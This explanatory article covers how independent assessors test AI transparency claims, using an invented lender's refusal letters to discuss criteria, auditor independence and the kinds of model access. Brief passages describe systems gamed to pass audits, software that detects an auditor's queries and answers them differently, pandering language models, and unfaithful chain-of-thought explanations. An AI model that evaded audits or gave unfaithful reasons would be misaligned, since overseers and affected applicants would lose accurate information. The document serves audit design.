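# AI assurance for transparency claims: how independent assessors check that a system is as transparent as its owner says

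## What AI assurance is and how it differs from declaring a system transparent

AI assurance is the practice of checking an AI system, or a claim about one, against stated criteria and telling the people who rely on it what the check found. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring means gathering data on how a system works and documents about its design and management. Evaluating means judging that material against agreed benchmarks, such as those in a technical standard or a regulator's guidance. Communicating means giving the result to the people who need it, usually in a report and perhaps one day in a certificate. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies doing this work in Britain and values their output in 2024 at about £1.01 billion.

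The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. A company's directors draw up its accounts, and investors must decide whether to believe them without seeing the ledgers, which few investors could understand anyway. An outside accountant therefore examines the ledgers and reports. Accountants later extended this method to non-financial matters under an international standard called ISAE 3000, which national bodies adopt. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020) and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) both define an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of its intended users, "other than the responsible party". Accountants would therefore not call it assurance when a company checks its system to satisfy itself, though the check may be useful.

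Transparency claims are awkward to assure. A transparency claim is a statement by a developer or deployer that some group of people can understand a system, its documents or its decisions. For example, an invented lender scores loan applications with a machine-learning model and refuses 12,000 of them a year. In each refusal letter, the lender names the three inputs ranked highest by an attribution method, a technique for estimating how much each input contributed to the score. The lender retrains the model every quarter, so a year's letters come from four successive models, roughly 3,000 from each. The lender says that its decisions are "fully transparent".

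### The parts of an engagement

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, adopted accountancy's five elements of an assurance engagement in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). These are a three-party relationship, a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

Assurance involves whoever is responsible for the system, the assessor who examines the claim, and the people who rely on the result. In the invented case, the lender is responsible for the system. Refused applicants rely on the result, and a regulator or an investor might too. The accounting standard adds the engaging party, who commissions the work. This will often be the lender as well, so the people with the most at stake in the result neither choose nor pay the assessor.

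The CDEI requires the subject to be something identifiable that an assessor can measure consistently. The refusal letters that the lender sent between January and March would qualify, but "our decisions" is too vague. Accountants also distinguish the subject from information about it, which leads to two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, the lender might measure how well its letters match the model's behaviour and publish a figure, which the assessor then checks. In a direct engagement, the assessor takes the measurement.

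Criteria are the benchmarks for an assessment, and they must be set before the evidence comes in so that the assessor cannot fit the test to the result. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and the accounting standard likewise excludes consulting from its scope. By that measure, much of what companies sell as AI auditing is advice, as the CDEI said in 2021. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best. Accountancy's definition of assurance requires criteria but does not specify who must write them. If it required an industry-wide standard, almost nobody could yet assure an explanation. Instead, an assessor can use criteria drawn up for a single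 engagement, provided that the people relying on the result can see and accept them.

Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Evidence for a transparency claim can easily meet the first requirement but not the second. Five hundred refusal letters are ample evidence of what the lender tells people, but they don't show whether the inputs it names drove the model's scores.

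In the conclusion, the assessor states, with a declared level of confidence, whether the information contains a material misstatement. The accounting standard counts omissions as misstatements. This rule is useful for AI assurance too, because a lender can mislead an applicant by omitting relevant facts from a letter in which every sentence is true.

### Who does the checking

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the thing, a second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The lender's own risk team does a first-party assessment when it tests the letters, and a bank does a second-party assessment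 when it tests them before buying the lender's loans.

An outside consultant who acts on the lender's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, regardless of whose name is on the report. ISO and IEC list consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users.

Self-assessment has advantages because the risk team knows the model and can inspect it without asking permission. A customer has its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to check carefully, but the bank in the example cares whether borrowers will repay and may not care much whether refused applicants understood their letters. The CDEI concluded that first- and second-party assurance will often be too weak to justify trust because of the business interests of companies in the supply chain. The public seems to hold a similar view. According to the UK government, people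 give as much weight to which organisation does the assurance as to how it does it.

However, the meaning of "assurance" is not settled. The UK government counts work by developers, deployers and outside firms alike as assurance. By contrast, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests calling a product team's check an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit, because the team lacks the independence that many definitions of an audit require. Readers who see the word in a company's document need to know who did the work before giving it any weight.

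### A declaration set against assurance

ISO/IEC defines a declaration as a first-party statement that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. The third-party equivalent is a certification. Even a formal declaration therefore depends on requirements, a review and a decision. The lender's sentence has none of these behind it, so it is a declaration only in the everyday sense, which is the sense the comparison below uses.

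| | The lender's declaration | Independent assurance of a narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The lender | An assessor with no stake in the result |
| What the speaker has tested | Nothing that the lender has named | For example, whether the three inputs in each letter did most to lower that applicant's score |
| What could prove it false | Unclear, since "transparent" has no threshold | A result below a threshold fixed in advance |
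| How long it holds | Indefinitely, through every retraining | Until the lender retrains the model or another stated condition fails |

The third row shows most of the difference. Suppose an applicant shows that her letter named the wrong inputs. The lender can reply that it also publishes a description of the model, that it answers queries, and that it never promised perfection. The claim "fully transparent" is compatible with almost any act of disclosure and almost any failure. By contrast, everyone can see when a lender fails to meet a criterion such as "in at least 95 of 100 sampled refusals, the named inputs are the three that lowered the score most".

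The period a claim covers also affects what an assessor can conclude. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which applies to claims about things that have already happened, from validation, which applies to claims about an intended future use. The lender's present-tense sentence covers both last quarter's letters and next quarter's. An assessor can verify the old letters, but any conclusion about the new ones depends on the model and the letter-writing process staying the same, and the lender makes changes four times a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its validity conditions, the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them fails.

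The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, says in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it throughout a system's life.

### Would it be enough to publish everything?

Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI companies cannot replace independent assessment by publishing whatever they can and letting people judge, an option the lender might also propose. Many details that bear on safety and security are legitimately confidential, and those that are published take expertise to interpret. The company also chooses what to release, so an outsider reading a favourable test result cannot tell under what conditions the company ran the test, whether the result generalises, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad one. Self-assessment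 has a poor record in other industries. They conclude that well-judged trust requires independent experts who have access to non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

Their argument concerns the safety and security of the most capable systems and expressly excludes companies that only deploy other people's models, so it only partly applies to a lender. The point about confidentiality is weaker for a credit model, which has less to keep secret than a frontier model and is less dangerous to disclose. Still, the CDEI notes that people who know too much about how a system works can adjust their inputs to get the result they want. The point about selection applies fully, because a lender that decides what to disclose will disclose what flatters it. The CDEI also warns of "empty explanations" that soothe people without informing them. Issuing more of these would increase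 disclosure without increasing trust.

A good objection to all this is that if the evidence stays confidential, outsiders have verified nothing and have only shifted their trust from the company to the assessor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes auditing as a way of turning untrustworthy practices into something auditors and the public can be comfortable with. It says this depends on professionalism, independence and institutional trust, which people have to build and do not always manage to. *Outsider Oversight* points to audits of companies' environmental and social records, where companies have selected, paid or employed their own auditors, standards have been vague, and nondisclosure agreements have kept findings secret until the company chose to share them. The CDEI cites the example of the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage-backed securities before the 2008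 crash.

Brundage and colleagues concede much of this. They cite the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard, ask auditors to disclose their financial ties, and recommend that outsiders receive at least a summarised or redacted report setting out the scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The remaining disagreement is about how much has to be public. The reply seems decisive against a bare certificate, but it has much less force against a published report that includes the criterion, the sample, the exclusions and the name of whoever paid. Readers of such a report cannot rerun the test, but they can judge whether the lender might have failed it. Assessors do not yet publish these details in a uniform way, and *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the lack of reporting standards as itself a barrier to meaningful transparency. Even a full report only supplies information, which,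 as Diakopoulos stresses, regulators, courts or citizens still have to understand and act on.

### What "transparent" can mean

Under the UK's principles for AI regulation, systems should be "appropriately transparent and explainable", and the government leaves each regulator to work out what that involves. People often use "transparent", "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, but an assessor has to distinguish between them because each requires different evidence.

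Transparency concerns whether people affected by a system receive information about it, such as the fact that a model is making the decision, what data it uses, who built it and how well it performs. Interpretability is a property of the model. A scorecard with ten inputs and ten fixed weights is interpretable because a person can work through it by hand, while a model that combines thousands of decision trees is not. Explainability is the ability to tell a person why the system produced a particular output, which a company may have even when nobody can follow the model as a whole. A lender could publish every parameter of an uninterpretable model without helping applicants understand its decisions. It could also give each refused applicant an accurate reason while keeping everything else about the model secret.

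Explanations themselves come in several forms. The invented lender uses feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. In a common version the numbers add up to the gap between this applicant's score and a reference score, such as the average over all applicants:

score = reference + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where each a is the contribution of one input. Say the reference is 620, the lender approves anyone at 600 or above, and one applicant scores 570. The method might assign −35 to missed payments, −12 to a short time in the current job, −10 to high card balances and +7 to income, which together make the gap of −50. The lender's letter would name the first three. The numbers depend on the reference: measured against successful applicants only, the same refusal could produce a different ranking.

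A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision, such as "had your income been £4,000 higher, we would have approved the loan". It is a second set of inputs, as close as possible to the applicant's own, for which the score reaches 600. An applicant can act on this more easily than on a list of contributions, and cannot safely derive one from the other. Missed payments may account for −35 points, but a clean record would not necessarily have added 35, because in most machine-learning models the effect of one input depends on the values of the rest. A single refusal usually has many counterfactuals. A slightly lower card balance combined with another year in the job might also have led to approval, so the lender has to choose which counterfactual to put in the letter.

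Language models offer a third form of explanation, the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that a model produces before its answer. If the lender used a language model to read bank statements, the output might begin with remarks on irregular income and two overdrafts and end with a recommendation to refuse. Attributions and counterfactuals come from procedures run on the model, which an assessor can repeat, whereas written reasoning is more output from the model itself. It reads like a record of how the model reached its decision, and it may be one, but the model generated it in the same way as any other text, and its fluency is no evidence that the overdrafts influenced the refusal.

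## Turning a transparency claim into criteria that can be tested

An assessor can't test a lender's claim that its decisions are "fully transparent" until the lender specifies who the information is for, what it covers and what they need it for. A 40-page technical description might be enough for a regulator's data scientist but leave a refused applicant unable to understand the decision. A letter that names missed payments may satisfy an applicant who wants to know what went wrong, but it won't help one who suspects that the model gives lower scores to everyone in her postcode.

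People who write standards face the same problem. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield and colleagues (2021) describe the drafting of what they believe was the first standard on transparency, for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. The drafters sometimes could not foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it as IEEE 7001 in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022).

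### The IEEE definition and its levels

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to that stakeholder.

A refusal letter can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. If the system recorded missed payments but the letter gives card balances as the reason, the letter is false. If the letter correctly states that the applicant rents her home, but renting had no effect on her score, the statement is true but irrelevant. A printout of the whole model would contain every cause of her refusal but would not be meaningful to her.

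Winfield and colleagues distinguish five groups of stakeholders. Two are non-expert groups: users, and the wider public, including bystanders. The other three are expert groups, made up of safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). The table gives the draft's levels for two of the groups, as shortened by Winfield and colleagues and worded for robots only.

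| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an existing standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
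| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also covers the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The drafters set level 1 at what well-designed systems already offered. They made the higher levels harder to meet, and some of these called for techniques that were still under research in 2021. At every level, the assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably has the required property.

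Winfield and colleagues try this out on RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot for a voice. An earlier risk assessment had found that a child might come to believe the bear cares for them, and that the lack of a data log would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a log. It goes group by group:

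- Users: levels 1 and 2. Parents get a manual that covers the risks and how to guard against hackers, and there is an interactive online guide for parents and children.
- The public: level 1. The bear announces itself as a robot when it powers up or wakes.
- Certifiers: level 2. The bear has a toy safety certificate, and certifiers can see descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it.
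- Investigators: level 2, because of the log.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses: level 2, because they can obtain the ethical risk assessment.

The result is a profile of five scores instead of a grade. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues consider a bare statement of compliance misleading. The profile is more useful because a parent can see from it, for example, that nobody can ask the bear why it did something, which level 3 would require. Winfield and colleagues don't specify how high a system should score for each group, and recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide.

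However, nobody in this exercise compares the manual with the bear's behaviour or asks a parent to predict what the bear will do next. By the same standard, the lender could claim level 3 if applicants count as users, because a letter that gives reasons is a written version of the "why did you just do that?" function. It could make the same claim if it picked the three reasons at random. A strict assessor might object that random reasons are not honest and so fall outside the definition, but the levels include no procedure for finding out that the reasons are random.

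This weakness matters more now than it did in 2021. A working "why" function was hard to build then, so an assessor who found one learned something about the system's design. Today a developer can attach a language model to almost any system, and the model will produce a fluent answer whether or not it has access to the reasons for the system's behavior.

*Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviewed 28 studies that propose or apply ways of evaluating transparency. Checklists were the most common method, appearing in nine of the studies. Nineteen studies referred to a legal or ethical framework, but few traced their tests to specific obligations. A checklist can include hard questions, but the easiest items to write and to tick are about whether a document exists.

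It still makes sense to check for existence first, because the check takes little effort, two assessors will usually agree on the answer, and a lender that keeps no log of its reasons leaves others very little to examine.

A credit decision also fits the five groups badly, even though Winfield and colleagues list loan recommendation systems among those the standard covers. The user of a credit model is arguably the loan officer, which would put the applicant among the public and bystanders. The levels for that group concern whether a machine identifies itself and what data it collects, but a rejected applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down.

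### Separating existence from truth

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement institute, separates giving an explanation from giving an accurate one, which the IEEE's levels combine. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for NIST by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), lists explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. The explanation principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, whether or not these are correct, informative or intelligible. The lender's random reasons would meet this principle but fail explanation accuracy, which requires an explanation to reflect correctly how the system arrived at its output. Many researchers call this property faithfulness.

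An explanation's accuracy does not depend on whether the decision was right. The model may correctly refuse credit to someone who would have defaulted, while the letter gives him the wrong reason.

An explanation is meaningful if its intended recipients understand it. Phillips and colleagues warn that this can conflict with accuracy, because the audience may not understand a detailed account of a system and a short one leaves things out. The lender's letters name three inputs and omit the rest of the model. An assessor who demanded maximum meaningfulness and maximum accuracy would fail every letter, so she must decide how much detail applicants need and then test whether the letters are accurate at that level.

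The principle of knowledge limits is that a system should operate only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a photograph of an apple and should answer that it found no bird. The lender's model might face a similar problem with an applicant who has just moved to the country and resembles nobody in the training data. The lender could accurately tell him in a letter that his short credit history lowered his score, without telling him that the model had little basis for scoring him. Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on testing whether systems follow this principle.

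It seems reasonable to hold a model to a stricter standard of explanation accuracy than people meet, because the model is much easier to check. Anyone with access to it can rerun it with one fact about a loan applicant changed, which nobody can do with a human loan officer. The officer's letters might well fail the standard too. Phillips and colleagues themselves review experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made, and they conclude that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable.

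NIST's principles help with the quality of an explanation but not with its subject. For that, an assessor can turn to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), which carries the number ISO/IEC 12792. It sorts information about AI systems into four levels:

- context, such as effects on workers, consumers and the environment
- the system, including its intended and precluded uses, its limitations and its logs
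- the model, including its algorithm and how the developer built it
- the datasets, including their origin, biases and preparation.

Using the headings in the ISO/IEC taxonomy, a lender can replace "we are transparent about our model" with "we disclose its functional limitations", which at least gives an assessor something to look for. But a lender cannot pass or fail the taxonomy, because it is only a classification. Its contents list also has no separate heading for the reasons behind an individual decision, so it is more useful for checking the lender's documentation than its letters to applicants.

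### What "meaningful" means in law

European lawmakers use the word "meaningful" too, and there it determines what a company owes the people it turns down. (The invented lender works in pounds, so EU law would reach it only if it also lent to people in the EU.)

Two articles of the EU's AI Act concern transparency to different people. Article 13, which will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, is for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 13 also requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". An assessor will find "correct" much easier to test than the combination of "concise" and "complete". A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, but a credit applicant is neither, so Article 13 does not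 require transparency to applicants.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a listed high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where no other EU law already grants it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 will probably matter most when a human makes the decision using the system's output.

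Article 86 does not define "meaningful". The best guide is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the same word in the GDPR. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score. According to the Viennese court that dealt with the case, the information she received showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the profile that led to the refusal.

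The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It compared the language versions of the GDPR, in which the word is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Spanish, and held that the meanings complement one another. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It may be enough to tell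 her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is easy to follow but untrue. The expert's longer list was meant for checking whether an explanation is true. A person who receives only a concise explanation can rarely tell, so someone with access to the model has to check for them.

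Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. The CJEU held that a company which believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed case by case. Authorities and courts can therefore examine information that is withheld from an applicant, but a private assessor still needs the lender's agreement.

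In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC plausibly argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense in Article 86, given the shared wording and purpose. BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. This is harder to reconcile with the CJEU's requirement that explanations be concise, because a letter covering data quality, validation and oversight as well as the refusal would be long. BEUC is asking for official guidelines on the point.

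### Four criteria for the lender

None of these sources supplies a number that the lender's letters could fall short of. To get one, the assessor and the lender first have to fill in what the claim left out. In the invented case, the recipients are refused applicants. The subject is the reasons for each applicant's own refusal, as her letter gives them. The use is deciding whether to challenge the refusal, or what to change before applying again. They then agree on four criteria:

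- C1: The letters state the reasons logged by the system, with an error rate under 5% at 95% confidence.
- C2: In at least 90% of refusals, at 95% confidence, neutralising the three named inputs lowers the refusal score more than neutralising three random ones.
- C3: Applicants who read the letter predict better than others which changes would alter the decision.
- C4: C1 to C3 still hold after each retraining.

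C1 to C3 roughly follow the IEEE's three conditions of honesty, relevance to causes and meaningful form. None of the four criteria covers NIST's "knowledge limits" principle, so the lender could meet them all while scoring people its model has no basis for scoring.

An assessor can test C1 by comparing letters with logs. The confidence level protects against a lucky sample. Suppose she finds two errors in 50 letters, a rate of 4%. This does not satisfy C1, because a process that got 8% of letters wrong would do at least as well more than one time in five. She needs a result that a process with an error rate of 5% or more would match or beat at most one time in 20. If the Viennese court was right about the facts, Dun & Bradstreet's answer to CK would have counted as an error under a criterion like this. But C1 cannot catch a mistake in the log. If the attribution method picks out the wrong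 inputs, the system will log the wrong reasons, and letters that repeat them will count as correct.

That is why the lender also needs C2. The refusal score is the number of points by which an applicant falls short of the 600 required for approval, so the applicant who scored 570 has a refusal score of 30. To neutralise an input, the assessor replaces it with a neutral value, such as the average over all applicants, and runs the model again. If the contributions in this applicant's case added up, neutralising missed payments, time in the job and card balances would raise her score by 57 points to 627, and her refusal score would drop from 30 to −27. Neutralising three random inputs would usually lower it much less. A lender that chose its reasons at random would beat the random inputs only about half the time, far short of 90%.

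C2 is still a weak test. The inputs ranked fourth, fifth and sixth might often beat three random ones too, so a lender that passes can claim that its letters list inputs that mattered, but not that they list the ones that mattered most. The assessor could require the top three, but where several inputs matter about equally, a letter could then fail solely because of the lender's choice of reference.

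To test C3, the assessor needs human participants. Phillips and colleagues describe a suitable method, in which participants see an input and the system's output and then predict what the output would be if the input changed in a particular way, an ability researchers call simulatability. The comparison group is essential, because many people would guess without the letter that paying bills on time helps. The lender could easily pass C1 and C2 but fail C3, because it tells the applicant that her card balances counted against her but not how much lower they would have had to be. C3 is also the least precise of the four criteria as written, since "better" could mean one extra correct answer. The assessor has to set the margin and the confidence level before the study begins.

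Without C4, the lender could pass in January and still be quoting the result in December, three models later.

The percentages are choices that somebody has to justify. With an error rate just under 5%, nearly 600 of the year's 12,000 letters could misstate the logged reasons. C2 allows up to 1,200 refusals in which the named inputs do no better than random ones. If the two kinds of failure affected different applicants, almost 1,800 people a year could receive a bad letter from a lender that had met both criteria. The lender benefits from loose thresholds, so applicants, or an organisation that represents them, should be able to object to the percentages before testing begins.

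## Choosing the assessor, the access and the level of assurance

Once the criteria are agreed, the lender needs someone to test whether they are met. The firm that sold it the attribution software would be a poor choice, even though it knows the method best, because a finding that the letters name the wrong inputs would count against its own product.

An accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules. She is still right that two developers could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that assessors have to demonstrate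 their independence rather than just claim it.

### Showing independence

A lender that controls the scope of an assessment can get a favourable report without interfering in the tests. It might ask the assessor to look only at refusals in which one input dominated the score, where almost any attribution method would identify that input correctly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, but apparently with too narrow a scope to change employers' behaviour much.

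The assessor should not have helped to design the system she examines, and Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep assurance strictly separate from consulting. The drawback is that the people who built the letter-writing system could probably find its faults fastest, but the assessor can learn some of what they know by interviewing them.

Control over publication matters too. Frontier developers typically give outsiders access under confidential contracts, and according to Brundage and colleagues they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A lender with a veto could commission an honest report every year and publish only the favourable ones. To prevent this, the contract should require both sides to publish a summary whatever the result. The lender still needs a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditors can publish its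 objections along with how they dealt with them.

The assessor's past and future employers also matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between audit firms and the companies they audit, in either direction, and say that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company. Frontier AI is such a small field that strict rules could exclude most qualified people, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical remit. Because a lead auditor might then serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, they suggest requiring the lead to sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Credit scoring is an older field with more practitioners, so lenders have less need for such exceptions.

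### The "auditee pays" problem

An assessor is less independent when the company it audits pays it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. An outside organisation paid by the audited company gets 2, and they place most third-party audits of algorithms today at this level. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than that company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access.

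With a fixed fee, the assessor earns the same whether the letters pass or fail, but the hope that the lender will hire her again next year may still give her an incentive to pass them. Financial auditors limit this incentive by monitoring the share of a firm's income that comes from one client, typically against a benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that those percentages would work for frontier AI, because it has too few clients.

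Someone else could pay the assessor, and Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, funds run by a regulator, levies on the industry, and business customers. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. However, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry, academia and civil society, warns that insurance is not a ready-made way to promote assurance and will mainly address legal liability. That seriously limits its use for transparency claims, because an applicant who never discovers that her letter gave the wrong reasons will never sue, and so costs the lender's insurer nothing. A fund run by a regulator would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have to choose assessors well, and careful lenders would share the bill with careless ones. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how such funding models perform and recommended none of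 them, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

Other remedies leave the lender paying but make it harder for the assessor to act on the incentive:

- Disclosure of interests costs little, and there is some evidence that publishing the terms of an audit improves its quality when the client pays. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and a reader who learns that the lender supplies a third of the assessor's income cannot tell how far to discount the report.
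- Standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, recommends a baseline called AEF-1, which includes the rule that payment must not depend on results. Terms that fix the tests too tightly would stop an assessor from following up a surprise.
- Accreditation means that an outside body checks whether an assessor is competent and impartial. The checks take money and time, which favours large firms. Desai makes a similar point about the companies under assessment: if the process becomes too expensive, smaller developers will go without.
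- A body that audits the auditors could inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat it, and withdraw their credentials. Brundage and colleagues take as their model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal.

The oversight body is the most ambitious of these remedies. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* (2026) would add public registers, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, published disciplinary outcomes and, if insurers offer it, compulsory indemnity cover. Governments would need years to set this up, and a government or the industry might capture the body. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several governments appoint board members and bringing in people from outside both AI and auditing. They also concede that financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest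 and box-ticking even since the post-Enron reforms. An oversight body still seems worth having, because an assessor who expects someone to repeat her work has a reason to do it properly. The lender can't wait for one, but it can agree to a fixed fee, publish the contract and disclose any other business it does with the assessor.

### Three ways to vouch for an assessor

An assessor can be independent and incompetent. The UK government compared three ways of showing customers that an assurance provider is any good.

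Professional certification or registration applies to individuals. The government thinks this option has the most potential in the near term and has planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework. The government considers a regulated profession premature, partly because nobody has settled which combination of skills the work needs. Audit firms currently train their own people because courses are expensive and of little practical use to auditors.

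Process certification applies to a procedure, such as a particular way of testing for bias. It would be the most informative option for the lender, because the result for C2 depends heavily on how the assessor chooses neutral values and random inputs. But assessors combine procedures differently for each client, and a certificate could lead people to think that experts agree on a method when they don't. Certification is also slow. Under the Common Criteria, a cybersecurity scheme, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't take part because of the cost.

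Accreditation applies to firms. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently, but there are still few standards it can use to accredit AI assurance firms.

In September 2025 the government found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also cited a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A lender choosing an assessor therefore can't rely on certificates alone and has to ask for earlier reports, the names of the people who will do the work, and an explanation of how they would test C2.

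### What each kind of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an assessor choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its parameters and gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes to the input or parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, including code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

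Some researchers argue that black-box methods often produce unreliable explanations. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the assessor's choice of queries shapes the findings. Altering inputs and observing the outputs can fail to identify which inputs cause the result. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing its underlying reasoning.

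White-box access helps most with showing that something is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a language model panders to users' politics. Without access to the model's internals, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering. If she can inspect the model's internal state and finds no trace of the user's politics, she has much stronger evidence that the model will not pander in that way. An assessor could run a similar check for an applicant's postcode. Finding a trace would be harder to interpret, since a model can hold information without using it.

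*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, since black-box access can be necessary but insufficient. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice, and an assessor can reuse them after the developer changes the model, provided that the inputs and outputs keep their form. This is particularly useful for a lender that retrains its model every quarter.

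But the results only show how the lender's system behaves if that is the system the assessor is querying. She can submit old applications and compare the scores with those the lender recorded at the time. A match makes it likely that she has the right model, but it would not expose a program that detects her altered applications and scores them differently. She has to read the code or run the model herself to rule that out.

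| Question about the lender | Access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the letters match the logged reasons (C1)? | Letters and logs, with no access to the model |
| Does neutralising the named inputs lower the refusal score (C2)? | Black-box, if the lender returns scores as well as decisions |
| Can people predict which changes would alter the decision (C3)? | Black-box, plus the letters and human participants |
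| If a language model reads bank statements, how close was it to the opposite recommendation? | Grey-box, to see the probabilities |
| Which reference score produced the ranking in the letter? | Outside-the-box, to see the code and settings |
| Does the model reconstruct postcode from other inputs? | White-box, plus applicants' data |

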